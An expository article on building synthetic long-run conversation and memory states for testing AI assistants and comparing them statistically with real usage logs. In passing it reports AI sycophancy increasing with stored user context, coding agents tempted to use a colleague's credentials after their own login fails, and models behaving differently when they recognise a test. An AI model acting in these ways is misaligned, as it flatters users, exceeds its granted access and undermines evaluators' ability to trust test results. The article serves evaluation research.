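# Statistical comparison of synthetic long-run AI test states with real deployment data

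## What is a synthetic long-run state, and what should it resemble?

A long-run state is everything an AI system carries into its next step after long use: the conversation history, stored notes about the user, files, and results from tools. To make a synthetic long-run state, testers invent these parts themselves, or have a language model invent them, and start the test from there.

Testers build synthetic long-run states because an assistant can behave differently after weeks with one person than in a first exchange, and a test that starts with an empty chat cannot detect the difference. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) gave five models the same requests for personal advice, with and without a user's earlier conversations in context. In three of the five, over-agreeable answers increased most when the model received a profile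 distilled from those conversations. A fourth, GPT 5.1, showed no significant change with either the conversations or the profile.

### What the model receives at each step

A deployed language model retains nothing between replies, so the software around it assembles one long text before each reply and passes it in. *Context windows*, a documentation page from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, defines the context window as all the text a model can reference when generating a response, including the response itself. The input for each turn contains every user message and reply so far, along with the developer's standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the results those tools return. The largest Claude windows held a million tokens (word fragments) in mid-2026, though accuracy and recall decline as the text grows.

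When a conversation outgrows the context window, it needs compaction, in which the application prompts the model for a summary and replaces the original conversation with it. This can lose details. Notes carry information from one conversation to the next. Anthropic's *How context affects Claude's performance and cost* describes an arrangement in which the model writes a note on Tuesday and the software inserts it before the user's first message on Thursday.

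The collection of such notes is the memory store. Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PersistBench*, a benchmark of the harm that stored memories can do, write the store of user $u$ as a set of statements $\mathcal{M}_u = \{m_1, \dots, m_n\}$. In the simplest design the model receives the whole store followed by the user's new query $q$:

$$p = [\mathcal{M}_u \,\|\, q], \qquad y \sim f_\theta(\cdot \mid p)$$

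Here $\|$ joins two pieces of text, $f_\theta$ is the model, and $y$ is its response. In a conversation already under way, the history goes between the two pieces of text. Other designs search the store and insert only the entries that seem relevant.

Synthetic states are possible because the past reaches the model only through $p$ and any files or notes it can fetch later. If testers could write all of these exactly as real use would have left them, the model would respond just as it would after real use, but it is hard to know what real use would have left.

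What a synthetic long-run state should resemble depends on the product and the date. In 2024, ChatGPT saved memories during a conversation, mostly on strong cues such as a request to remember something. Since April 2025, according to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, a background process has also compiled memories from past chats, and the June 2026 version revises them as time passes, so that a planned trip to Singapore becomes a past one. The same user would have different stored memories under each design. The target of a comparison is therefore always a deployment distribution, meaning how often each kind of state occurs in real use of a given product over a given period.

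### Why testers do not simply wait

Jain and colleagues' study also shows how slowly real states accumulate. They recruited US college students who already used chatbots regularly, gave them a chatbot with one continuous conversation, and paid each $75. After two weeks, the 38 participants in the final analysis had made an average of 90 queries each (range 14 to 277) and built up 34,416 tokens of context. At that pace, a history of 200 exchanges takes about a month.

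Other researchers have used or recommended similar time spans. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,400 adults in which those assigned to an AI system completed 12 sessions over three weeks. *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) cites earlier work that recommends allowing at least four weeks for non-linear patterns to emerge.

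Researchers can reuse real histories. For example, Jain and colleagues collected theirs with GPT 4.1 Mini and then gave them to other models. But researchers can't access most long histories for privacy reasons.

### How testers build a state instead

Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2026) give that obstacle as their reason for building the histories in *DynamicMem* from scratch. This benchmark of long-term memory has ten invented users, each with 15 months of activity in 16 applications, from email and banking to fitness tracking.

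Construction begins with a persona and a timeline. Xie and colleagues took ten short character descriptions from an existing collection and had a language model expand each into a fixed profile, including age, occupation, income band, household and attitude to risk. They divided the 15 months into five quarters. For each quarter, the model first wrote a background of weather, holidays and news for the user's region, then derived changes in what the user owns, does and prefers, each with a stated cause. For example, one user's New Year effort to relieve back pain led them to acquire home gym equipment, start a strength routine three times a week and develop a preference for structured workouts. The ten timelines contain 383 such changes.

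The next step turns the timeline into records. In *DynamicMem* these are mostly application logs. For example, a user obtains a certification by email, announces it on LinkedIn and acts on it in WhatsApp. The result is 17,715 logged actions and about 2.2 million tokens per user, more than twice what the largest Claude context windows hold. Most other benchmarks produce chats. *MemConflict* (2026) prompts a model with an outline, the planned updates, some distracting facts and a required number of turns, and the model writes both sides of one session. The output is a constructed history, a past that the tested system did not take part in, so another model wrote the replies that the system will read as its own. Testers can reduce that mismatch with a user simulator, a language model that plays only the user while the tested system writes its own replies, but they then have to run every session.

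Testers can then build the memory store by replaying the history in chronological order and letting the memory system write its own entries, as *SubtleMemory* (2026) does. Xie and colleagues did this with five memory systems and saved a snapshot of each store at the end of every quarter. The choice of system matters a lot. The only evidence that one invented user preferred technical white papers and webinars was a single email. The SimpleMem system retrieved that email at the first three checkpoints, but by the fourth, repeated workshop and cooking logs had crowded it out. Pulipaka and colleagues skip the history and write the memories directly.

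Finally, testers give the system the synthetic history and ask it questions. *From Recall to Forgetting* (2026) uses both common methods, either placing the whole history in the context window or letting a memory system ingest it and retrieve entries on demand. In *DynamicMem*, each system receives only the logs up to a given checkpoint and must reconstruct the user's current profile or act on it, for instance by setting search filters. Reconstruction scores fell by 4.4 to 16.7 points between the first and last checkpoints, depending on the system.

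Checking one user's timeline by hand took over five hours in a pilot, so Xie and colleagues wrote seven rules and had a model find and repair violations, such as two appointments at the same hour or a seasonal habit that never ends. People then read 190 chains of events and judged 97% coherent in intent and 98% consistent with the change they were meant to express. None of these checks compared the logs with real ones. Some may make the logs less realistic, since real people do double-book themselves. The procedure also requires every planned change to leave a trace in the logs, but a real user may change jobs and never mention it. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark "may still miss rare behaviors and platform-specific idiosyncrasies" found in real logs.

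### Plausibility, frequency and prediction

"Realistic" can mean three things here, and evidence for one of them often passes for evidence of another.

Resemblance can mean that a single state looks plausible, which a reader can judge from one transcript. Generation prompts usually aim for this. *DyadMem* (2026), for example, asks the model for an "utterly real chat log" from an ordinary person with a temper, who wanders off topic and vents.

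Resemblance can mean that a set of states has realistic frequencies, which nobody can judge from one transcript. The prompt in *Compare Before You Pack* (2026) specifies that 70% of turns have 12 to 42 words and 30% have 110 to 210, so that length does not reveal where the important facts are. It also requires every history to have four chapters, with an explicit change in the user's situation in the third. A hundred histories that all change at the same point would not pass as a sample of real use, even though any one of them might pass for real.

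Or it can mean that behavior measured on the set predicts behavior in deployment. Some notation helps to separate this from the question of frequency. Sort states into kinds $k$. Let $P(k)$ be the share of each kind in deployment and $Q(k)$ its share in the test set. Let $f(k)$ be the probability that the system fails in a real state of that kind, and $g(k)$ the same for a constructed one. Then

$$\text{deployment failure rate} = \sum_k P(k)\,f(k), \qquad \text{test failure rate} = \sum_k Q(k)\,g(k).$$

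Suppose, with invented numbers, that an assistant fails in 30% of constructed states where the user has changed jobs and in 2% of the others. If every test state contains a job change, the measured failure rate is 30%. If only 5% of real states contain one, the same failure probabilities give $0.05 \times 30\% + 0.95 \times 2\% = 3.4\%$. The two rates differ only because job changes are more frequent in the test. Now suppose that real job changes are easier to handle than constructed ones, and the assistant fails in only 15% of them. The true rate is then about 2.7%, but a test set with job changes in 5% of its states would still give 3.4%.

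Plausibility appears in neither sum, but it matters indirectly because a system that recognizes a constructed state as a test may act differently, which moves $g$ away from $f$.

Test states can look about equally realistic and still produce very different failure rates, as an experiment on coding agents shows. Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, cut 100 real coding sessions partway through and had a model playing the user continue each one for up to three exchanges, steering toward a chosen temptation. In one scenario, the agent's own login fails while a colleague's valid credentials sit in a nearby file. For a subset of the continuations, a judge model compared each with real transcripts and chose the more realistic. It picked the continuation 42% of the time, compared with 43% for the untouched source sessions, and the figure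 for continuations varied little between scenarios. It picked scenarios built entirely from scratch 29% of the time. Yet the share of sessions in which the agent misbehaved ranged from 1% to 94%, depending largely on which scenario the experimenters had chosen. The experiment was not designed to measure how often a colleague's credentials are within reach in ordinary work.

### Stress tests and estimates

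Lim and Neo's approach is sound for a stress test, which is meant to find whether a system can fail and under what conditions. Waiting for those conditions to arise at their natural rate would waste most of the effort. But to estimate how often failures occur, testers need the conditions to appear at their real frequencies, unless they know those frequencies and weight the results to match.

*PersistBench* is a stress test that its makers partly present as an estimate. Pulipaka and colleagues had a language model propose pairs of memory sets and queries, scored each pair by how reliably it made three target models fail, and used a tree search to develop the highest-scoring pairs. They then tried the top pairs on three more models, padded the memory sets with unrelated entries, and had people confirm that every case was coherent and natural. Across 18 models, the median failure rate was 53%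 for letting irrelevant memories leak into answers and about 97% for deferring to the user's beliefs because of stored memories. For both rates, a case counted as a failure if at least one of three responses was bad.

This is strong evidence that stored memories can distort answers. When the researchers swapped memories at random between cases, leakage fell by a factor of 2 to 12, so much of it depended on which memories were paired with which cases. But the paper also describes the belief cases as ones that "approximate deployment risk", and the method does not support that, because a search that rewards failure produces a set rich in failures. Human reviewers judged plausibility, but nobody measured how often such pairings arise in real use.

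### A running example

As an example, an assistant's developers might test it on a set of constructed states, each with a 200-turn history and a store of 60 memories. A turn here is one user query and its response, as in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which analyzes donated ChatGPT records. Two hundred turns is an ordinary length for a constructed history, though benchmarks count turns differently. The histories in *Compare Before You Pack* have between 224 and 288 turns, but its prompt refers to two-turn questions and answers, so it apparently counts each message as a turn, which would make its histories about half as long by the definition used here. LoCoMo, a widely used benchmark, averages about 300 turns over as many as 35 sessions, according to *Memory is Reconstructed, Not Retrieved* (2026). At the token count per exchange in Jain and colleagues' study,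 200 turns is about 76,000 tokens, which fits easily in a current context window.

Sixty memories is high compared with the averages in real users' records. Dash and colleagues found 2,050 entries, or about 32 each, in the records of 65 people who had used ChatGPT regularly for at least 90 days. Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, found 7,051 entries from 766 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, about 9 each. Both studies counted the entries ChatGPT wrote, so a user's store may have held fewer on any given day. It is also unlikely that 200 turns would produce 60 memories. Even in conversations that triggered at least one memory, Dash and colleagues' data contain about 9 entries per 100 prompts, which would yield 18. The example only makes sense if the store also holds notes from older conversations that have left the window, and the constructed states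 have to be consistent with that longer past.

Both numbers are features, meaning quantities that testers can compute from a state and compare between constructed and real states. Two states can match on both and still differ in other features, such as how often the subject changes, how many user turns correct the assistant, how many statements contradict each other and how many stored entries are out of date. Even for the two simplest features, it matters how often each value occurs. The median user in Zaman and Hoque's sample had sent 427 prompts in all, and the middle half ranged from 150 to 1,203. A test set in which every history has exactly 200 turns lacks this spread, even if each history reads convincingly.

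## Which records of real use can serve as the standard of comparison?

Testers need a reference sample, a set of real records that stands in for the deployment distribution, to learn what spread of lengths, topics and memories a test set should have. No existing sample represents long-run states well. The largest public ones consist mostly of short chats. Those that cover the same people for years are small, closed to outsiders, or not made up of conversations.

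### What each kind of record leaves out

A product's developer holds the fullest records of its use. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, drew two samples from Microsoft's logs of the English-language interface of Bing Copilot, a consumer chatbot. One contains about 1,000 conversations from each day between April and September 2024. The other contains every conversation that 11,905 people had in those six months, linked by account login or cookie. To follow people from their first chat, the researchers removed everyone who had used Copilot in the three months before that period. Both samples are therefore a poor standard for long-run states, because they leave out the longest-standing users.

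Researchers outside AI companies mostly use WildChat. *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) offered free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to anyone who agreed to the release of their chats, through Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Users needed no account, so the main clue that two conversations came from one person is a scrambled IP address. Addresses can change mid-conversation, and several people can share one. Without accounts, the service also had no memory store to record.

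WildChat's users were unusual too. Hicke and Tomlinson found that they most resemble Copilot's most active users in their topics and purposes. In a later release of WildChat, 39% of conversations begin with the same 500 characters as others in a group of at least 100, which suggests that software sent many of the prompts.

For coding agents, the public records are session logs that developers leave in their code repositories. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar et al., 2026) collects sessions from people who installed Entire.io, a tool that logs each session and links it to the resulting code. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen et al., 2026) combines an early version of that collection with chat histories found by searching GitHub, which another tool, SpecStory, had exported as text files. Unlike WildChat, these logs include the agent's file edits and commands. But they omit companies'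 private code and any developer who keeps session logs private. About 62% of the SpecStory sessions don't identify the agent, and none identifies the model.

SWE-chat also misses some failures, because a developer who abandons the agent's work entirely never saves the log to the repository. A model rated the success of the recorded sessions at 73.2 out of 100 on average. Baumann and colleagues estimated that this average would fall to 58.6 if developers abandoned 20% of all sessions and those scored zero. About 16% of the recorded sessions come from Entire.io's own repository, so one team's habits have a large influence on the data.

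Donated histories come closest to the long-run states of a chatbot. For *Bowling with ChatGPT*, Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) recruited 300 people through Prolific, a site for paid research participants. The participants obtained their ChatGPT histories using their right of access under the EU's data protection law, then donated them to form the InVivoGPT dataset. WildChat's users knew in advance that others would read their chats, whereas most of these conversations took place before anyone asked for them. But donors needed at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity, which excludes light users. They all lived in the United States, Germany, Italy, France or Spain, and people with the most sensitive histories may have declined to take part.

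Dash and colleagues counted memory entries from 80 InVivoGPT donors. They found the entries by searching for messages from the tool ChatGPT uses to save memories. This method dates each entry but gives no snapshot of the memory store, and it probably misses whatever ChatGPT's background process compiles from past chats.

A separate collection covers countries that InVivoGPT omits. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) draws on complete ChatGPT histories that 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan exported and donated. Zaman and Hoque used the same donations but excluded people with ten or fewer messages, so their memory counts also describe the more active users.

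Commercial behavior logs track individual people for the longest time. *BehaviorMem* (Wang, Fang et al., 2026) built its benchmark, BehaviorMemBench, from a random sample of 2,000 users of the Chinese shopping site Taobao, keeping the 1,194 with at least 50 visits. The logs contain browsing, favorites and purchases, but no conversation or AI replies. They could serve as a standard for the shopping part of a synthetic activity log like those in *DynamicMem*, but not for a chat history.

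| Records | Size | Dates | What they follow over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Copilot logs | 175,061 conversations sampled by day; 812,650 from 11,905 users | April to September 2024 | A person, for up to six months |
| WildChat, first release | 1.04 million conversations | April 2023 to April 2024 | An IP address |
| SWE-chat, September 2026 release | Almost 18,000 sessions | January to September 2026 | A code repository |
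| SpecStory exports | 14,789 sessions from 1,441 repositories | September 2024 to April 2026 | A code repository |
| InVivoGPT | 138,231 conversations from 300 users | December 2022 to January 2026 | A person, for 714 days on average |
| Four-country donations | 202,590 conversations from 1,252 users | December 2022 to February 2026 | A person |
| BehaviorMemBench | 913,271 visits by 1,194 users | February 2023 to June 2026 | A person, for up to three years or more |

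### The standard moves

Between its April and September 2026 releases, SWE-chat grew from 205 repositories to 707, and the share of sessions from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, fell from 85% to 68.8%. If the September release contains all the April sessions, they make up about a third of it, and only about 61% of the newer sessions came from Claude Code. The share of agent-written code that survived into the developer's saved version also rose, from 44.3% to 59.4%. A constructed set that matched the April release could therefore fail the same comparison with the September release.

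Only records that follow individuals can show whether an aggregate trend arose because people changed their habits or because different people arrived. In the Copilot logs, simple factual lookups fell from 62.4% of conversations to 49.2% in six months. Hicke and Tomlinson found that individual users changed little and that newcomers with different habits drove most of the shift. Testers constructing histories could reproduce the aggregate trend by having every invented user gradually move from lookups to harder tasks, but few real histories would look like that.

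### Matching the sample to the test

Testers should first match the reference sample to the test on product, period, language and user group. The period should begin after the last major change to the model or its memory, because the memory design determines what gets stored. Language is the simplest to match. For example, an English test set needs only the English part of WildChat's first release, which is 53% of the turns.

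User groups are harder to match. Karnam and colleagues applied InVivoGPT's entry requirements to a later WildChat release, and 837 of its 2.6 million apparent users qualified. A random 300 of those averaged 2.6 turns per conversation, compared with 6.0 in InVivoGPT. So real, heavy users from different services can differ more than twofold in turns per conversation, even when they meet the same entry requirements.

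If a sample contains the right groups in the wrong proportions, testers can reweight it. Let $\hat P_g(k)$ be the share of states of kind $k$ among the records of group $g$, and $w_g$ that group's share of all states in deployment. The corrected estimate is

$$\hat P(k) = \sum_g w_g\,\hat P_g(k), \qquad \sum_g w_g = 1.$$

The Copilot user sample needs this correction because it includes about 250 people for each number of active days from 1 to 50 or more, although most real users are active on only a few days.

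Weights should be based on the number of states, not the number of users, because a heavy user passes through many more states than a light one. The 837 qualifying WildChat users are only 0.03% of all WildChat users, but they account for about 7% of conversations if they average 418 each, as in the random sample of 300. Weighting by user would therefore give them almost no weight. No weighting can make up for a group that is missing altogether, such as Copilot's long-standing users.

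Records selected for variety are useful for finding kinds of state that a test omits, but their frequencies are no longer those of real use. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) reports that users drawn evenly from WildChat were not necessarily more diverse than recent synthetic datasets, partly because many of those users only discuss code. After filtering and deliberate selection, 5,000 WildChat users were more diverse than every synthetic set in the comparison.

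### How much difference is normal

Two samples of real use never match exactly, so a distance between constructed and real histories means little by itself. Testers also need a baseline, which is the same distance computed between two sets of real records.

Steigerwald, Rudolph and colleagues (2026) show in *GEMCo* how to build a standard of comparison. They had 124 real e-mail counseling conversations in German that they could not publish, and 86 substitutes written by counselors and role-players. To compare how often counselors used each of nine kinds of intervention in the two sets, they computed the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with nothing in common. They also split the real conversations into random halves 1,000 times and found an average divergence of 0.0016 between the halves. The divergence between the substitutes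 and the real conversations was 0.0035, larger than in 96% of the splits, so the difference was small but probably not due to chance.

For the other end of the scale, they compared two English-language counseling collections with the real data. With a coarser division of the text, those scored 0.27 and 0.31, compared with 0.020 for the substitutes. Differences in language and format inflate the two higher scores, but the substitutes are still much closer to the real data than a collection that merely shares their subject.

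Other researchers score real records the same way as synthetic ones. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) scores 200 real conversations as if a model had generated them, and redraws the real samples up to 50 times to see how much the scores vary. In *Beyond Individual Personas*, Liu, Khaziev and colleagues (2026) check the metric by comparing two samples from the same source, which should give a result close to zero.

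Comparing random halves of real data shows only the effect of sampling. Comparing two periods adds the effect of drift, which can be much larger. Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, compared the opening prompts of English WildChat conversations using MAUVE, a similarity score on which 1 is a perfect match. Random samples averaged 0.96, but earlier and later months averaged 0.54, and groups of users who differed in when they joined or how much they wrote averaged 0.61. A constructed set that scored 0.6 against real prompts would therefore fall well below the random samples, but would match real use at least as closely as the earlier and later months matched each other. Samples from different places averaged 0.05, though I would be wary of attributing that entirely to geography, since a few people sending templated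 prompts could dominate one city's sample.

 

For long-run states, testers should split the sample by person. If one person's conversations fall into both halves, the halves will look more alike than two independent groups of users would, and the baseline will be too strict. The halves should also be about as large as the samples in the main comparison, because small samples differ more by chance. Sample size is a serious limit for memory stores. Only 65 of the donors in Dash and colleagues' study had any memory entries, so each half would contain about 32 people. With so few people, the test could miss a real difference and place a constructed set within the normal range.

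### When the logs are private

Outsiders can begin with published aggregates. Steigerwald and colleagues' method needs only the overall frequency of each label in the withheld data and the results of the random splits, which the data's owner can compute. Hicke and Tomlinson published the full prompts they used to classify conversations by purpose and topic, so testers can label constructed conversations the same way and compare the shares. But they give Copilot's message counts only relative to a starting value, so testers can't compare length directly. Aggregates also tend to cover one feature at a time, so they can't show, for example, whether the people with the longest histories also make the most corrections.

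Privacy protection adds further limits. Clio, a 2024 system for summarizing Claude conversations, has a model remove private details and releases only large clusters of similar chats, without a formal guarantee. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, provide one through differential privacy. A procedure $M$ satisfies it if, for any two datasets $x$ and $x'$ that differ by one record and any set of outputs $E$,

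$$\Pr[M(x)\in E] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(x')\in E] + \delta.$$

When $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are small, adding or removing one record barely changes what the procedure is likely to publish. Urania groups similar conversations, adds random noise to the group sizes and skips groups that appear too small. It then counts keywords in each group, again with noise, and a model writes the summary using only the most frequent keywords.

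In Urania a record is one conversation, but a long-run state can draw on hundreds. When $\delta = 0$, a guarantee of $\varepsilon$ per conversation weakens to $k\varepsilon$ for a person with $k$ conversations. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM* (2026), a study of image generation, keeps $\varepsilon$ at or below 0.04 per conversation. For someone with 461 conversations, the InVivoGPT average, the same release would guarantee only $\varepsilon \approx 18$, which is almost no protection. Publishers can instead treat each person as one record, but this makes noise a bigger problem. With the standard Laplace method and $\varepsilon = 0.04$, a count of people is off by 25 on average. That error is negligible in a count of a million users, but it makes a count of a few dozen people with very long histories unusable. In the image study, noise prevented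 precise comparisons of features such as word counts even with conversations as records.

Another option is to ask the developer to run the comparison. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, did something similar at OpenAI. They compared failure rates on about 100,000 WildChat conversations with rates in the company's own traffic, found them broadly related, and published only aggregate results. The same arrangement would work for features of long-run states if testers supplied the constructed set and the measurement code, and the developer returned the distances between that set and its real records. Outsiders can't check the result, so they should at least ask how the developer chose the records, what dates and how many people they cover, and how far apart the records are when those people are split into two halves.

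Testers can also collect donated conversations themselves. They can't use InVivoGPT, because Karnam and colleagues don't share it with third parties and will delete it within three years of finishing their research. Its participants received $7 each, $2 for a survey and $5 for their conversations, which comes to $2,100 for 300 people before optional files and recruitment fees. For testers who need long histories, this is much cheaper than the $75 per person that Jain and colleagues paid for two weeks of new conversation.

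## Which statistical methods show how far two sets of histories differ?

Comparing a reference sample with a constructed set is a two-sample problem. The real histories $x_1,\dots,x_m$ come from one distribution, $P$, and the constructed histories $y_1,\dots,y_n$ come from another, $Q$. Testers see only the samples and must infer whether $P$ and $Q$ differ. They use a distance to measure the size of the difference and a statistical test to check whether chance could explain it. The methods also apply to long-run states, but most published applications concern short chats, simulated users or agent benchmarks, and their results may not carry over.

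### Distances for one feature

Suppose four real histories have 50, 100, 200 and 450 turns, and four constructed histories have 200 each. Both sets average 200 turns, so comparing their means shows no difference.

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic does find one. Let $F_X(z)$ be the share of real histories with at most $z$ turns, and $F_Y(z)$ the same share for constructed ones. The statistic is the largest gap between the two:

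$$D = \sup_z \left|F_X(z) - F_Y(z)\right|$$

In the example, half of the real histories have fewer than 200 turns and none of the constructed ones do, so $D = 0.5$. The statistic does not depend on how far apart the values are, so $D$ would still be 0.5 if the longest real history had 4,500 turns instead of 450.

The Wasserstein distance takes the size of the differences into account. For a single numerical feature it is the whole area between the two curves:

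$$W = \int \left|F_X(z) - F_Y(z)\right| dz$$

This is the average number of turns that testers would have to add to or cut from each constructed history to reproduce the real lengths, using the pairing that requires the fewest total changes. Here it is $(150 + 100 + 0 + 250)/4 = 125$ turns. With the 4,500-turn history it rises to about 1,138, so one extreme record can dominate the result. Taking the logarithm of each length first reduces that effect.

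For features with categories instead of numbers, such as the topic of a conversation, testers can use the total variation distance:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k \left|P(k) - Q(k)\right|$$

Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to any event. For the exact turn counts in the example, it is 0.75, because only a quarter of the real histories have 200 turns. But it treats 199 and 200 turns as no more alike than 50 and 450, so testers have to group lengths into ranges first, and the result depends on the ranges they choose.

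Total variation has the most direct link to test results. Suppose a system fails with probability $f(k)$ in states of kind $k$, whether they are real or constructed. Then the error in the measured failure rate has a limit:

$$\left|\sum_k P(k)f(k) - \sum_k Q(k)f(k)\right| \le \mathrm{TV}(P,Q)\,\Big(\max_k f(k) - \min_k f(k)\Big)$$

Moving probability from one kind of state to another changes the failure rate by at most the probability moved times the difference between the two failure probabilities. In the earlier job-change example, the total variation distance is 0.95 and the failure probabilities differ by 28 percentage points, so the limit is 26.6 points. This equals the gap between the measured failure rate of 30% and the true rate of 3.4%. The limit no longer holds if constructed states are easier or harder than real states of the same kind.

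### Distances for many features at once

A constructed set can match real use on each feature separately but still combine the features wrongly, for example by pairing lengths with corrections at random.

Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012), in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, introduced tests that compare all the features together. They define the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) as the largest difference that any function $f$ from a chosen class can show between its averages in the two distributions:

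$$\mathrm{MMD}(P,Q) = \sup_{f}\ \Big(\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}[f(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{y\sim Q}[f(y)]\Big)$$

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov and Wasserstein distances fit the same formula with other classes of function. For MMD, a kernel determines the class. A kernel $k(x,y)$ is a similarity score for two histories, such as the Gaussian kernel $\exp(-\|x-y\|^2/2\sigma^2)$, which is 1 for identical lists of features and close to 0 for very different ones. With a kernel, nobody has to search through functions, because an estimate of the squared MMD needs only similarities between pairs:

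$$\widehat{\mathrm{MMD}}^2 = \frac{1}{m(m-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}k(x_i,x_j) + \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}k(y_i,y_j) - \frac{2}{mn}\sum_{i,j}k(x_i,y_j)$$

Testers add the average similarity among real histories to the average similarity among constructed ones, then subtract twice the average similarity between the two groups. If both groups come from the same distribution, the result is zero on average.

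The kernel determines which differences the test can detect. According to Gretton and colleagues, a polynomial kernel of degree two detects only differences in means and variances, whereas a Gaussian kernel can detect any difference given enough data. As a rule of thumb, they set $\sigma$ to the median distance between histories in the pooled sample. Testers should also put features on a common scale, or a count in the hundreds will outweigh a rate between 0 and 1.

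An MMD value has no units, so it is hard to judge whether 0.03 is large. But the method can show where the sets differ. Testers can score any history by subtracting its average similarity to the constructed set from its average similarity to the real set, then read the highest-scoring histories to see what the constructed set lacks.

### Distances for text

Comparing the text of histories requires another step, because almost no two histories are identical. Usually, an embedding model first turns each text into a list of numbers, so that similar texts get similar lists. A clustering algorithm then sorts all the texts, real and constructed together, into $K$ clusters. Testers can then compare $P(c)$ and $Q(c)$, the shares of real and constructed texts that fall into cluster $c$.

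One measure of the difference is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_c P(c)\log\frac{P(c)}{Q(c)}$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence $\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)$ compares how real texts ($P$) and constructed texts ($Q$) are distributed across clusters. It is large when the constructed set rarely contains something common in real use. Swapping $P$ and $Q$ gives a different number, which is large when the constructed set often contains something rare in real use. $\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)$ is infinite if any cluster contains real texts but no constructed ones, because the formula then divides by zero, and the swapped version is infinite in the opposite case.

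The Jensen-Shannon divergence avoids this by comparing both distributions with their average, $M = \tfrac12(P+Q)$:

$$\mathrm{JS}(P,Q) = \tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,M) + \tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,M)$$

Its maximum is 1 with base-2 logarithms and about 0.69 with natural logarithms, so figures from different papers may be on different scales.

Pillutla, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *MAUVE*, compare $P$ and $Q$ with every possible mixture $R_\lambda = \lambda P + (1-\lambda)Q$, instead of only the even one. Each value of $\lambda$ gives one point on a curve, with $c$ a fixed scaling constant:

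$$\Big(e^{-c\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\|R_\lambda)},\ e^{-c\,\mathrm{KL}(P\|R_\lambda)}\Big)$$

The MAUVE score is the area under this curve. One coordinate falls when the generator produces text that people rarely write, and the other falls when it fails to produce text that people do write. Pillutla and colleagues found that the score agreed better with human judgments of generated text than earlier measures did. But they tested it on passages of at most 1,024 tokens, and a 200-turn history is about 75 times as long. Testers would have to split or summarize such a history before embedding it, and that choice affects what the score can detect.

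Clustering also creates a distance where none exists. Even if $P$ and $Q$ are identical, two finite samples will not fall into the clusters in exactly equal shares. With natural logarithms and reasonably full clusters, the expected Jensen-Shannon divergence from chance alone is about

$$\frac{K-1}{8}\left(\frac1m + \frac1n\right).$$

With 500 clusters and 5,000 texts per side, the formula gives 0.025. With 50 texts per side, most clusters are empty and the formula is no longer accurate. If the clusters are equally common, two samples of 50 texts from the same distribution have a score of about 0.63, close to the maximum. Small samples therefore need far fewer clusters.

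### Why "no significant difference" does not mean a match

A standard two-sample test assumes that $P$ and $Q$ are the same and rejects this assumption only if the distance is larger than chance would usually produce. Failing to reject it may mean that the sets match, or that the sample was too small to reveal a difference.

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test makes this easy to see. Gretton and colleagues give a result that Smirnov published in 1939 for the case where both samples come from the same distribution. For large samples,

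$$\Pr\left[\sqrt{\tfrac{mn}{m+n}}\;D > x\right] \approx 2\sum_{j=1}^{\infty}(-1)^{j-1}e^{-2j^2x^2}.$$

The right-hand side is 5% when $x$ is about 1.36, so with 50 histories per side the threshold for $D$ is about 0.27. Suppose 45% of constructed histories but only 30% of real ones have fewer than 100 turns. A test of that size will usually miss this true gap of 15 points. With 5,000 histories per side, the threshold falls to about 0.027, so the test will detect a difference of three or four points that may have no effect on the system's behavior.

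A more sensitive statistic would help detect some differences, but no statistic can guarantee detecting every difference at a fixed sample size. Gretton and colleagues show why with a construction that applies well to synthetic data. Suppose a generator can only replay histories from a stock of 2,500 real ones. A test set of 50 drawn at random from that stock has about a 61% chance of containing no repeats. It then looks exactly like 50 fresh draws from real use, so no test on those 50 could show that the generator will never produce anything new.

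### Testing for a match

To support a claim that two sets match, testers need an equivalence test. They first fix an equivalence margin $\delta$, the largest difference they will treat as harmless. The starting assumption is that the true difference is at least $\delta$, rather than zero as in an ordinary significance test, and the data must rule this out. For a difference between two shares or averages, the usual procedure at the 5% level is to compute a 90% confidence interval and declare equivalence only if the whole interval lies between $-\delta$ and $+\delta$.

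Suppose 60% of real histories and 57% of constructed ones have more than 200 turns, and the margin is 5 points.

| Histories per side | Observed difference | 90% interval | Significantly different? | Equivalent within 5 points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | −3 points | −19 to +13 | No | No |
| 5,000 | −3 points | −4.6 to −1.4 | Yes | Yes |

With 50 histories per side, the data show neither a statistically significant difference nor equivalence. With 5,000, they show both, because the difference is real but smaller than the equivalence margin.

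Equivalence tests need large samples. To have an 80% chance of showing that two shares near one half agree within 5 points, testers need about 1,700 histories per side, even if the true shares are identical. Memory stores therefore can't currently be tested to a tight margin. Dash and colleagues' study had 65 people with entries, and with 65 people per side, the confidence interval for the difference extends about 14 points in each direction.

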